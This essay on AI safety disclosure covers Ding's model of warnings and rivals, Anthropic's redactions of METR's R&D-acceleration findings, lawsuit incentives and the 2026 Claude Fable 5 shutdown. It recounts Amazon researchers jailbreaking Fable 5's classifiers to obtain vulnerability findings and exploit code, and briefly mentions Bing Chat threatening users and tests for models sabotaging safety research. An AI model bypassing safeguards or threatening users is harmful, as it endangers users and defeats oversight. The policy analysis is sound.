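OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) left out the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, because the company didn't want rivals to copy its achievement quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained that the 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training set.

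OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 at the same time. The company described the model's risks while keeping its training methods secret, so that secrecy did not prevent it from publishing a card.

A competitor would probably most like to see a developer's training methods and data, since it could copy what worked and skip the failed experiments. Hall and colleagues note that AI companies have generally preferred to hide how they collect data and how they train and fine-tune their models. Readers of a safety report mostly don't need these details. To judge whether a model helps people work with dangerous viruses, they need to know what testers asked it to do and how well it did. They may also need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, but a developer can tell them that without publishing the data.

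Test designs are less sensitive, though a rival could use a good hacking test to make its own model better at hacking, because developers can train a model towards almost anything they can score. The rival could also use the test to find dangers it would otherwise miss. A report should describe the tasks, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the scores. It can leave out the questions, which would spoil the test if they got into later training data.

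Details of safeguards help attackers more than competitors. If a rival copies a filter that works, the public is safer, though the developer loses a selling point. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that when researchers publish a software flaw, designers of other systems learn what to avoid. Readers of a system card need to know how often a safeguard fails and against what sort of attack, but not the exact prompts that defeat it.

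The fact that a capability is possible is much harder to leave out. To warn software companies that a model is good at finding security flaws, a developer has to disclose that skill, and rivals can read the warning too. They then know that this line of research can work and that someone may be ahead of them.

The argument that safety documentation helps competitors is weaker after launch than while the model is still inside the company. Once a model is released, competitors can pay for access and test it themselves, so a system card gives away little about its abilities. For example, publishing cybersecurity scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash would hardly have helped Google DeepMind's rivals, who could measure the model's performance themselves.

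### Ding's model of a warning and a rival

In November 2026, Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, modeled the choice facing a developer that has tested an unreleased AI system and found proof that it is dangerous. The developer can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders patch software or tighten access, but a rival also sees it and then decides whether to keep to its research schedule or speed up.

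The warning proves that the hazard exists but contains no scores or methods, so the rival has to guess how advanced the developer is. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a warning suggests progress. This gives the rival a new reason to hurry, because it may be falling behind, but also a reason not to, because rushing now looks riskier. In the earlier models of disclosure, the cost of publishing was a fixed sum. Here it depends on how the rival reacts, which in turn depends on which developers choose to publish.

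The symbols below are Ding's, with simple numbers for an example. Gains and losses are in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Share of developers with proof of a hazard that are advanced | 0.6 |
| *u* | Probability that the developer is advanced at which speeding up just pays for the rival | 0.5 |
| *b* | What a developer gains by warning, from a lower risk of accident and any reward | 1 or 2 |
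| *k* | Cost of preparing the warning, spread evenly between 0 and *C* | Varies |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning | 5 |
| *K_H* | Loss to an advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| *K_L* | Loss to a less advanced developer if the rival speeds up | 1 |
| *x* | Probability that the rival speeds up after a warning | To be found |

The value of *u* depends on the rival's costs and gains. Suppose speeding up costs the rival $5 million, including the added risk, and is worth $10 million if the developer is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Speeding up is then worthwhile only if the probability that the developer is advanced is at least 5 ÷ 10, so *u* is 0.5.

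An advanced developer expects to lose *K_H* × *x* if it warns, so it warns only when its cost *k* is below *b* − *K_H* × *x*. Costs run evenly from 0 to *C*, so the share of advanced developers that warn is

(*b* − *K_H* × *x*) ÷ *C*.

For less advanced developers, *K_L* replaces *K_H*. They have less of a lead to lose, so more of them warn.

Suppose *b* is 2 and the rival never speeds up. Then 40 per cent of both groups warn, and the rival, seeing a warning, puts the probability that it came from an advanced developer at 0.6. That is above 0.5, so the rival would want to speed up after all. Now suppose it always speeds up. No advanced developer warns, because each would lose at least as much as it gained, and the rival is hurrying to catch developers that aren't ahead. The only stable outcome lies in between, where warnings come equally from the two groups and the rival is indifferent:

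0.6 × (*b* − 2*x*) = 0.4 × (*b* − *x*), so *x* = *b*/4.

In general *x* = *b*/*b*†, where *b*† is the gain from warning at which the rival would speed up every time. Ding's formula for it is

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) ÷ (*q* − *u*),

which comes to 4 in the example. If *q* were no higher than *u*, a warning would never make the rival speed up.

| In 1,000 cases where a developer has proof | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
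|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn | 10% (60 of 600) | 20% (120 of 600) |
| Less advanced developers that warn | 15% (60 of 400) | 30% (120 of 400) |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 25% | 50% |
| Total speed-ups | 30 | 120 |

If the gain from warning doubles, developers send twice as many warnings and each one is twice as likely to make the rival speed up, so speed-ups quadruple. The rival still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a warning came from an advanced developer. An official who subsidized warnings and then checked only their accuracy and what kind of developer sent them would miss the increase in speed-ups.

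When *b* is 1, the model also allows an outcome in which nobody warns, because each developer expects its rival to read any warning as proof of a large lead. Ding considers this outcome fragile. A less advanced developer has more to gain from giving a warning, and a rival that understood this would not be alarmed by one.

### Accident risk and confidential reports

Warnings can be worth giving even if they sometimes prompt a rival to speed up. In Ding's illustration, each warning lowers the probability of an accident that would hurt the whole industry by three percentage points, and each speed-up raises it by four. Warnings then reduce risk on balance if the rival speeds up after fewer than three-quarters of them.

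With those figures, the 120 warnings at *b* = 1 each reduce the risk by two points on average, and the 240 warnings at *b* = 2 each reduce it by one point, so both sets prevent 2.4 accidents in total. The best result is at *b* = 1.5, where 180 warnings prevent 2.7 accidents. Beyond that point, paying developers more to issue warnings prevents fewer accidents.

Ding also shows that if a developer's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when doing so makes the accident less likely. Outside rewards such as publicity, a safe harbour or a subsidy could lead it to warn even when the rival's reaction would cause more danger than the defenders could prevent. A developer could also warn when doing so increases the overall danger if the warning protects its own customers while the faster race endangers other people.

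Confidential reports do much better in the model. Suppose *b* is 2 and a developer can report privately to defenders for a gain of 1.8, which is slightly lower because the report reaches fewer of them. An advanced developer that reports privately gives up 0.2 but avoids an expected loss of 2*x*. If *x* were above 0.1, every advanced developer would report privately, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. So *x* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Public warnings rise from 240 to 304, developers send another 64 reports privately, and speed-ups fall from 120 to about 30. If each private report lowers the risk of an accident by 2.2 percentage points, public and private reports together prevent about 9.3 accidents, nearly four times as many as before. These results assume that private reports don't leak.

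The same logic counts against compulsory public warnings. If the law required every developer with proof to publish it, the rival would put the probability that the sender is advanced at 0.6 and speed up every time, so each warning would raise the risk of an accident by one point. This suggests that a law should treat warnings about unreleased models differently from cards for products on sale, but it is not an argument against compulsory reporting to an official body such as the EU's AI Office.

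These results depend on fairly strong assumptions. Nobody has measured *q*, *u* or the losses for real developers, so the accident figures show only how the forces interact. Ding also assumes that the rival could still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival, and an advanced developer would benefit from announcing it. Real rivals also differ in how much spare computing power they have. With many kinds of rival, a larger reward does change what a warning implies about the sender, though less than it would if rivals didn't react.

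Ding's model covers a single warning, so it leaves out what companies learn about each other over time, including the signs of care that Anthropic hopes will make a race less intense. A rival in the model learns only that the hazard is real and that the sender may be ahead. Most system cards also contain benchmark scores, which a rival can use to judge the developer's progress directly.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

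Ding's best evidence that AI developers react to news of a competitor's progress comes from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by a jump in the performance of a new internal model, they set teams of AI agents to work on every prize problem still open. The agents had a proof 88 hours after the first one started.

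The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its proof. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. On this account, a false report that something was possible, with no details of method, was enough to start a very large effort.

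According to Scientific American, Buckmaster says that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that word of his work turned its attention to "forcing", the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. But OpenAI says that it assigned groups of agents to all the official versions from the start. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI learned from the rumour where to look, which would have been much more useful than learning only that there was something to find. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

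The episode supports one part of Ding's model, since a developer heard that a rival might be ahead and changed its plans within days. It is weaker evidence about safety documents, because OpenAI was reacting to gossip and nobody had published a warning. OpenAI's new model was also so much better at mathematics that the company might have tried the prize problems that month anyway. Evidence from a real safety warning is weaker still. Ding concedes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 affected OpenAI's release schedule.

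### Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence

One risk is that AI speeds up the development of AI. To assess it, readers need evidence of how fast a developer's models are improving, how the developer divides its computing power and how its staff spend their time. These are largely the same secrets that competitors want.

METR had unusually good access to such evidence at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work between 12 August and 29 October, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. A passage from METR in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists what Anthropic showed it, including figures on each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, scores for internal models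 and forecasts for a future one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its conclusions freely. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. METR also had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

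Anthropic let METR publish that research at the company had roughly doubled in speed, which is the fact most likely to alarm a rival in Ding's model, but withheld the details that could show a rival how to do the same. That makes its stated reason more believable, because a company that only wanted to avoid attention would have withheld the speedup too.

Outsiders still lost a good deal of useful information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the speed-up will continue. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46 per cent. If Anthropic bought more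 computing power to keep up with its faster researchers, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Tadepalli thinks this favours laws that restrict computing power for research, so lawmakers have a practical reason to find out which estimate is right.

The amount of redaction seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents might act against the companies using them, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR said that, except in cases noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Anthropic had once withheld less even on the speed of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five redacted passages in Anthropic's February report and other evidence that the company shared only with METR.

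Competition explains some omissions less well. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Publishing "about two" would have given ordinary readers a more accurate picture while giving rivals almost no useful information.

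Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The same day Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a committee that promises not to publish it. The committee might still leak it, and Anthropic may fear setting a precedent for other governments.

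### What competitors learn anyway

A developer that fears helping its rivals has to consider how much they already know. Researchers change employers and take their experience with them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recently joined Anthropic to work on its most advanced models, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. Rivals can also study released products and hear rumours. The Navier–Stokes rumour reached OpenAI before Alpöge and Buckmaster had published anything.

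Developers publish some of the same facts themselves. Mowshowitz points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That September, OpenAI had published figures on its own use of AI agents in research. A competitor that follows the industry closely would have learned less from METR's headline than the public did.

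Ding's model gives this reply some support. If a rival already knows exactly how advanced a developer is, it learns nothing new about the developer's progress from a warning. It learns only that the hazard is real, which makes rushing less attractive. A developer whose progress is already common knowledge should therefore lose little by warning.

But leaks can be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI heard through gossip that someone had solved a prize problem when nobody had, and a new recruit may know one team's methods but little about the rest of the company. A published document is more reliable, and it reaches every competitor at once, including those that can't hire the right people. The argument from leaks is therefore stronger for general facts, such as that a capability exists or that research is getting faster, than for the figures on training and computing power that Anthropic withheld.

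To find out how much safety documents speed up competitors, researchers would need rivals' internal schedules from before and after a disclosure. Ding suggests comparing the dates of rivals' decisions with the plans they had already made for computing power and releases. Researchers would also need to separate attempts to catch up from defensive steps, such as giving more security teams access to an existing model. If a rival brought forward a training run the week after a warning and recorded the warning as its reason, that would be strong evidence.

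An oversight body could also keep confidential records of every dangerous finding, published or not. Researchers could then check whether the most advanced developers warn less often, as the model predicts.

A trusted reader could classify each redaction by whether it hid a method, a test, a safeguard or a bare fact, and judge how long the hidden material would be useful to a competitor. Developers could then publish each passage after that time had passed. If rivals had already known most of the contents when the passages were redacted, Anthropic and others would have less reason to redact as much in future. If the passages described techniques that nobody else had found, the case for secrecy would be much stronger than it looks from outside. Mowshowitz would prefer something faster, and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

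## Whether candour brings lawsuits and government action

A developer is more likely to lose control of its private findings through a lawsuit than through a subpoena from Congress. In discovery, the stage before an American civil trial when each side can demand the other's relevant documents, a developer may have to hand over test results, staff messages and early drafts of a system card. People who write about a model's dangers therefore have to expect that an opposing lawyer may read their words to a jury.

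### How a finding becomes evidence

A written finding is useful to plaintiffs mainly because it shows what the company knew. Suppose testers report that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one in 50 long conversations, the company then launches it, and a patient is harmed. The report lets the patient's lawyers show that the company knew about the fault and launched anyway, whereas otherwise they would have to argue that it should have found the fault. In many states, a jury can then award punitive damages on top of compensation.

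Publication adds to the risk because any lawyer can read a system card before deciding whether to sue, whereas internal documents usually come out only if someone sues and the case reaches discovery. A published claim can also turn out to be false, and specific claims are easier to test than vague ones. A plaintiff can hire someone to check whether a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attacks, but has little to check if the developer writes only that its safeguards are strong.

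Laws against false statements can encourage vague ones. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements that a developer makes in good faith. The exception should protect an honest mistake, but a cautious lawyer may prefer to delete a specific figure rather than rely on it.

### Why companies avoid keeping records

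Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that without a legal duty to document dangers, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of them. They quote advice to companies from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. The engineer means to help, but the email may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises".

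They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California appeal court decision about a fire in a Ford Pinto after another car hit it from behind. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had shown the danger to the fuel tank and that fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Casper and colleagues argue that a duty to document would reverse the incentive. If every developer had to assess its models and keep the results, and courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its peers, thin documentation would look careless. They call this the "7D effect", for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". Nine of their 15 proposals for AI law are documentation requirements. Authorities would get the full documents and the public would get redacted versions.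 In February 2025 they checked seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, and found that none provided for courts to make this comparison.

An invented example illustrates the incentive not to investigate. Suppose a developer suspects a fault that, if left unfixed, will lead to a lawsuit over $100 million of harm. If the developer never investigates, the plaintiffs have a 30 per cent chance of winning, so its expected loss is $30 million. If it records the fault but doesn't fix it, their chance rises to 60 per cent and its expected loss to $60 million.

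The developer could also record the fault and fix it for $40 million. The fix makes the harm 80 per cent less likely and returns the plaintiffs' chance of winning to 30 per cent. The expected legal loss is then 0.2 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $6 million, for a total of $46 million. Of the developer's options, not looking for the fault costs the least.

Suppose the law requires developers to investigate and keep a record, and juries hold a missing record against the company. The plaintiffs' chance of winning against a developer that never investigated then rises to 70 per cent.

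| What the developer does | Expected cost with no duty | Expected cost with a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't investigate | $30 million | $70 million |
| Records the fault and leaves it | $60 million | $60 million |
| Records the fault and fixes it | $46 million | $46 million |

Under the duty, the developer's best choice is to record the fault and fix it. The duty works in this example only because it changes what happens in court. A fine of $1 million alone, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would raise the cost of not investigating from $30 million to $31 million, and the developer would still choose not to investigate.

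The price of the fix also matters. If the fix cost less than $24 million, the developer would do best to investigate and repair the fault even if it had no duty to do so. Companies have most reason to avoid records of faults that are expensive to fix, as faults in AI models can be.

Developers can object that compulsory records will lead to more regulation and lawsuits. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens and can harm companies. They reply that lawmakers would regulate only if the evidence persuaded them, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about the products it uses. This is a good argument for requiring records, but it concedes that honest records can cost developers money.

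### Why ignorance is a poor defence

The 30 per cent is the weak point in the case for silence. A company that never looked for a danger can lose in court for that reason alone, because courts ask what a reasonably careful maker would have known and whether the company warned people. The Pinto case also supports this reading. Ford's test reports hurt it because it sold the car without strengthening the fuel tank. If Ford had made that fix, the same reports would have shown that it was a careful manufacturer.

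A published warning can help a developer in court too. A customer who had a clear description of a fault will find it harder to argue that the company hid it. This protection is weaker against people who aren't customers, such as the victim of a cyberattack, who never read the system card of the model the attacker used.

Ignorance of a danger is least useful as a defence when other companies already test for it, because a plaintiff can ask why the defendant ran no similar tests. One developer's detailed model card can therefore increase the legal risk for competitors that publish nothing, even if no law requires them to publish. Few developers have published tests for newer risks, such as a model sabotaging safety research, so courts have no settled practice to compare a defendant's conduct with. This gives lawyers more reason to recommend silence about those risks, although they are among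 the ones outsiders understand least.

### The complaints against OpenAI

Lawyers suing AI developers read their system cards. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. Their complaint used the system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI had published less than three weeks earlier.

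In that card OpenAI compared the new model with GPT-4o on two kinds of test. On single requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent for responding safely. In conversations with several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT, it scored 73.5 per cent. The family's lawyers argued that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o for long conversations but judged its safety mostly on short ones. They also attacked the hurried testing before its launch.

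This is a very clear example of candour helping a plaintiff. OpenAI had built a harder test and published an unflattering result for its older model, GPT-4o, and the family's lawyers quoted it within weeks. They would have had less to quote if OpenAI had left GPT-4o out of the comparison. But the perfect score hurt OpenAI too, because it suggested that the original test was too easy. The family also sued for failure to warn, so saying nothing about a known weakness would also have been risky.

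The card probably didn't cause the lawsuit. The parents had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, which were far more damaging than the card's table of scores. OpenAI has also kept publishing long cards, including one for GPT-6 Astra a year later.

Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A developer could better protect itself against that allegation by telling parents plainly what might go wrong. A frank system card would help only a little if the company's advertising made the product sound safer.

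### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Governments can act much faster than courts. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered restrictions on both. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

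| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary about a jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks end with the controls still in place |
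| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest independent account. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

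The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within 90 minutes. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Because American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, the order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut both models down for everyone by 10 p.m.

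In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that the administration wanted to stop everyone, Americans included, from using the models, and used export controls as a legal tool to do so. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the relevant powers for software that people use over the internet.

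### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass was serious by definition if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and denied that the order was linked to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

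Other officials also blamed the company's response. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) said the company's handling of the problem had damaged trust. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter in their talks about the jailbreak.

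Anthropic disputed almost all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. The technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix any flaws. Anthropic wrote that it had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It added that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

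Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

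Anthropic also explained why Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work. The company screens requests with classifiers, small AI systems that look for dangerous uses, and had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones got through. By its account, the Amazon technique unlocked only harmless requests of this kind. Strict safeguards can therefore produce more reported failures than lax ones, because a developer with looser rules would have had no block to bypass. GPT-5.5, for example, could do the same work without a jailbreak.

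Anthropic has the better case on the technical question, because it named the models it tested, while the government published no evidence of its own. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders couldn't read Amazon's report. The dispute about conduct is harder to settle, because both sides' accounts of that Friday could be true. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier notice of a security threat, while officials described hours of fruitless calls.

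The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### Did Anthropic's warnings cause the order?

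Several commentators thought that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by talking so much about danger. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, wrote that no AI company had done more to warn the public or had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally". Siegler argued that Anthropic's endless calls for stronger controls had given the administration an excuse. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the company's emphasis on its models' power might now be working against it.

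The best evidence for this view comes from Sacks, who used Anthropic's own words to defend the order. He said the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic had also said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Officials who believed that would take a report of broken safeguards seriously.

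The rest of the evidence fits less well with the idea that candour led to the order. The order followed a finding by Amazon, and nobody has traced it to anything in the 319-page system card. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that OpenAI was also candid, rating GPT-5.5's cyber capability as "high" in the model's system card. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The government took no action against that model, which suggests that a frank card is not enough to trigger export controls.

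An official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. The administration soon acted on something like that rule when it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had not spent the spring describing its models as too dangerous to release, so capability explains the two cases together better than candour does. The administration still treated the companies unequally, because it made a request to OpenAI before a general launch but gave Anthropic an order after one.

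The administration had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos. According to the report, Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives.

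The episode is therefore weak evidence that governments punish frank system cards, but better evidence that a developer gets little credit for frankness when something goes wrong. Anthropic had said in advance that people would find some jailbreaks, and it had let the US government test the safeguards before launch. According to press accounts, officials still insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

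Fear of such treatment could still make developers more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic itself became more open, at least in private. It agreed to tell officials more and invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks through a new reporting programme. It also kept publishing long system cards.

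Anthropic may have had little choice about the private disclosures. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products. Outside testers may have become warier of reporting what they find. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking their company had "snitched".

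### Reputation and the fear that cards will get worse

Bad publicity can hurt a developer even without a lawsuit or government order. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind them, although other developers could have learned from one. Casper and colleagues think a report wouldn't have served Microsoft's public relations.

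Pessimists expect this pressure to make system cards worse as models become more dangerous. If the real risk rises, a company that wants to call it low has to mislead readers more. They also expect governments to be more willing to take drastic action, and leading companies to have more to lose from a delay. Such a company may want to keep its own government from regulating it, foreign governments from feeling threatened, the public from protesting and its staff from objecting.

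Outsiders may also find such cards harder to check, because companies will keep more of their methods secret and so base more of their conclusions on private evidence. Companies may also let AI models draft the cards before the models can do it well.

Employees may mislead readers without meaning to, because they believe a model is safe based on evidence that is weaker than they realize. Outside criticism could then help the company itself. Cards may also improve because AI can repeat experiments and read far more test transcripts than people can, and because companies may try harder as more depends on the result.

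The forecast is plausible, but the record so far is mixed. Anthropic's recent cards and Google's latest safety report are fuller than earlier ones, though Anthropic now withholds more about contaminated training data and the speed of its research. These cases can't refute the forecast, because it is about models more dangerous than today's.

Critics can add to the problem if they are harsher on a poor card than on a missing one, since a published card gives them errors to quote. Google's thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro made headlines, but even specialists took about three months to notice that GPT-5.2 Pro had no separate safety results. A company comparing the two cases might well decide to publish nothing.

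Critics can remove some of the advantage of silence by mentioning the silent companies each time they criticise a disclosure. If a developer admits to a training mistake, a reviewer can explain why its reassurances are unconvincing, then name a rival that hasn't revealed whether it made the same mistake and ask it to do so. This takes one extra sentence, but it will have little effect on customers who don't read reviews of system cards, which is probably most of them.

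### What a safe harbour could protect

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, workshop participants suggested safe harbours for those who report problems. They were particularly concerned about a developer, tester or public body that discloses a danger before anyone has a fix. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Pilots and other aviation staff report errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but gives no such protection for crimes or accidents.

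That system protects people from a regulator, but AI developers also fear lawsuits. Any protection from lawsuits would need careful terms. In the earlier example, suppose the law requires developers to record faults but forbids plaintiffs to use the records. A developer that records the fault but doesn't fix it again has a 30 per cent chance of losing, for an expected cost of $30 million. Fixing the fault still costs $46 million in total, so the developer leaves it unfixed. If the protection covers only developers that fix the fault within a set time, the expected cost of leaving it returns to $60 million, and fixing it becomes cheaper.

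American courts already have a narrow rule of this kind. Plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair as proof that a company was negligent before it, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Lawmakers could extend the rule to new tests that a developer runs on an old model. This might have stopped the Raine family's lawyers from using the GPT-4o figures in the GPT-5 card to prove negligence. It would have made OpenAI more comfortable publishing those figures, but it would also have weakened a bereaved family's case. A fairer version might keep the published figures out of court but still let plaintiffs demand the underlying tests.

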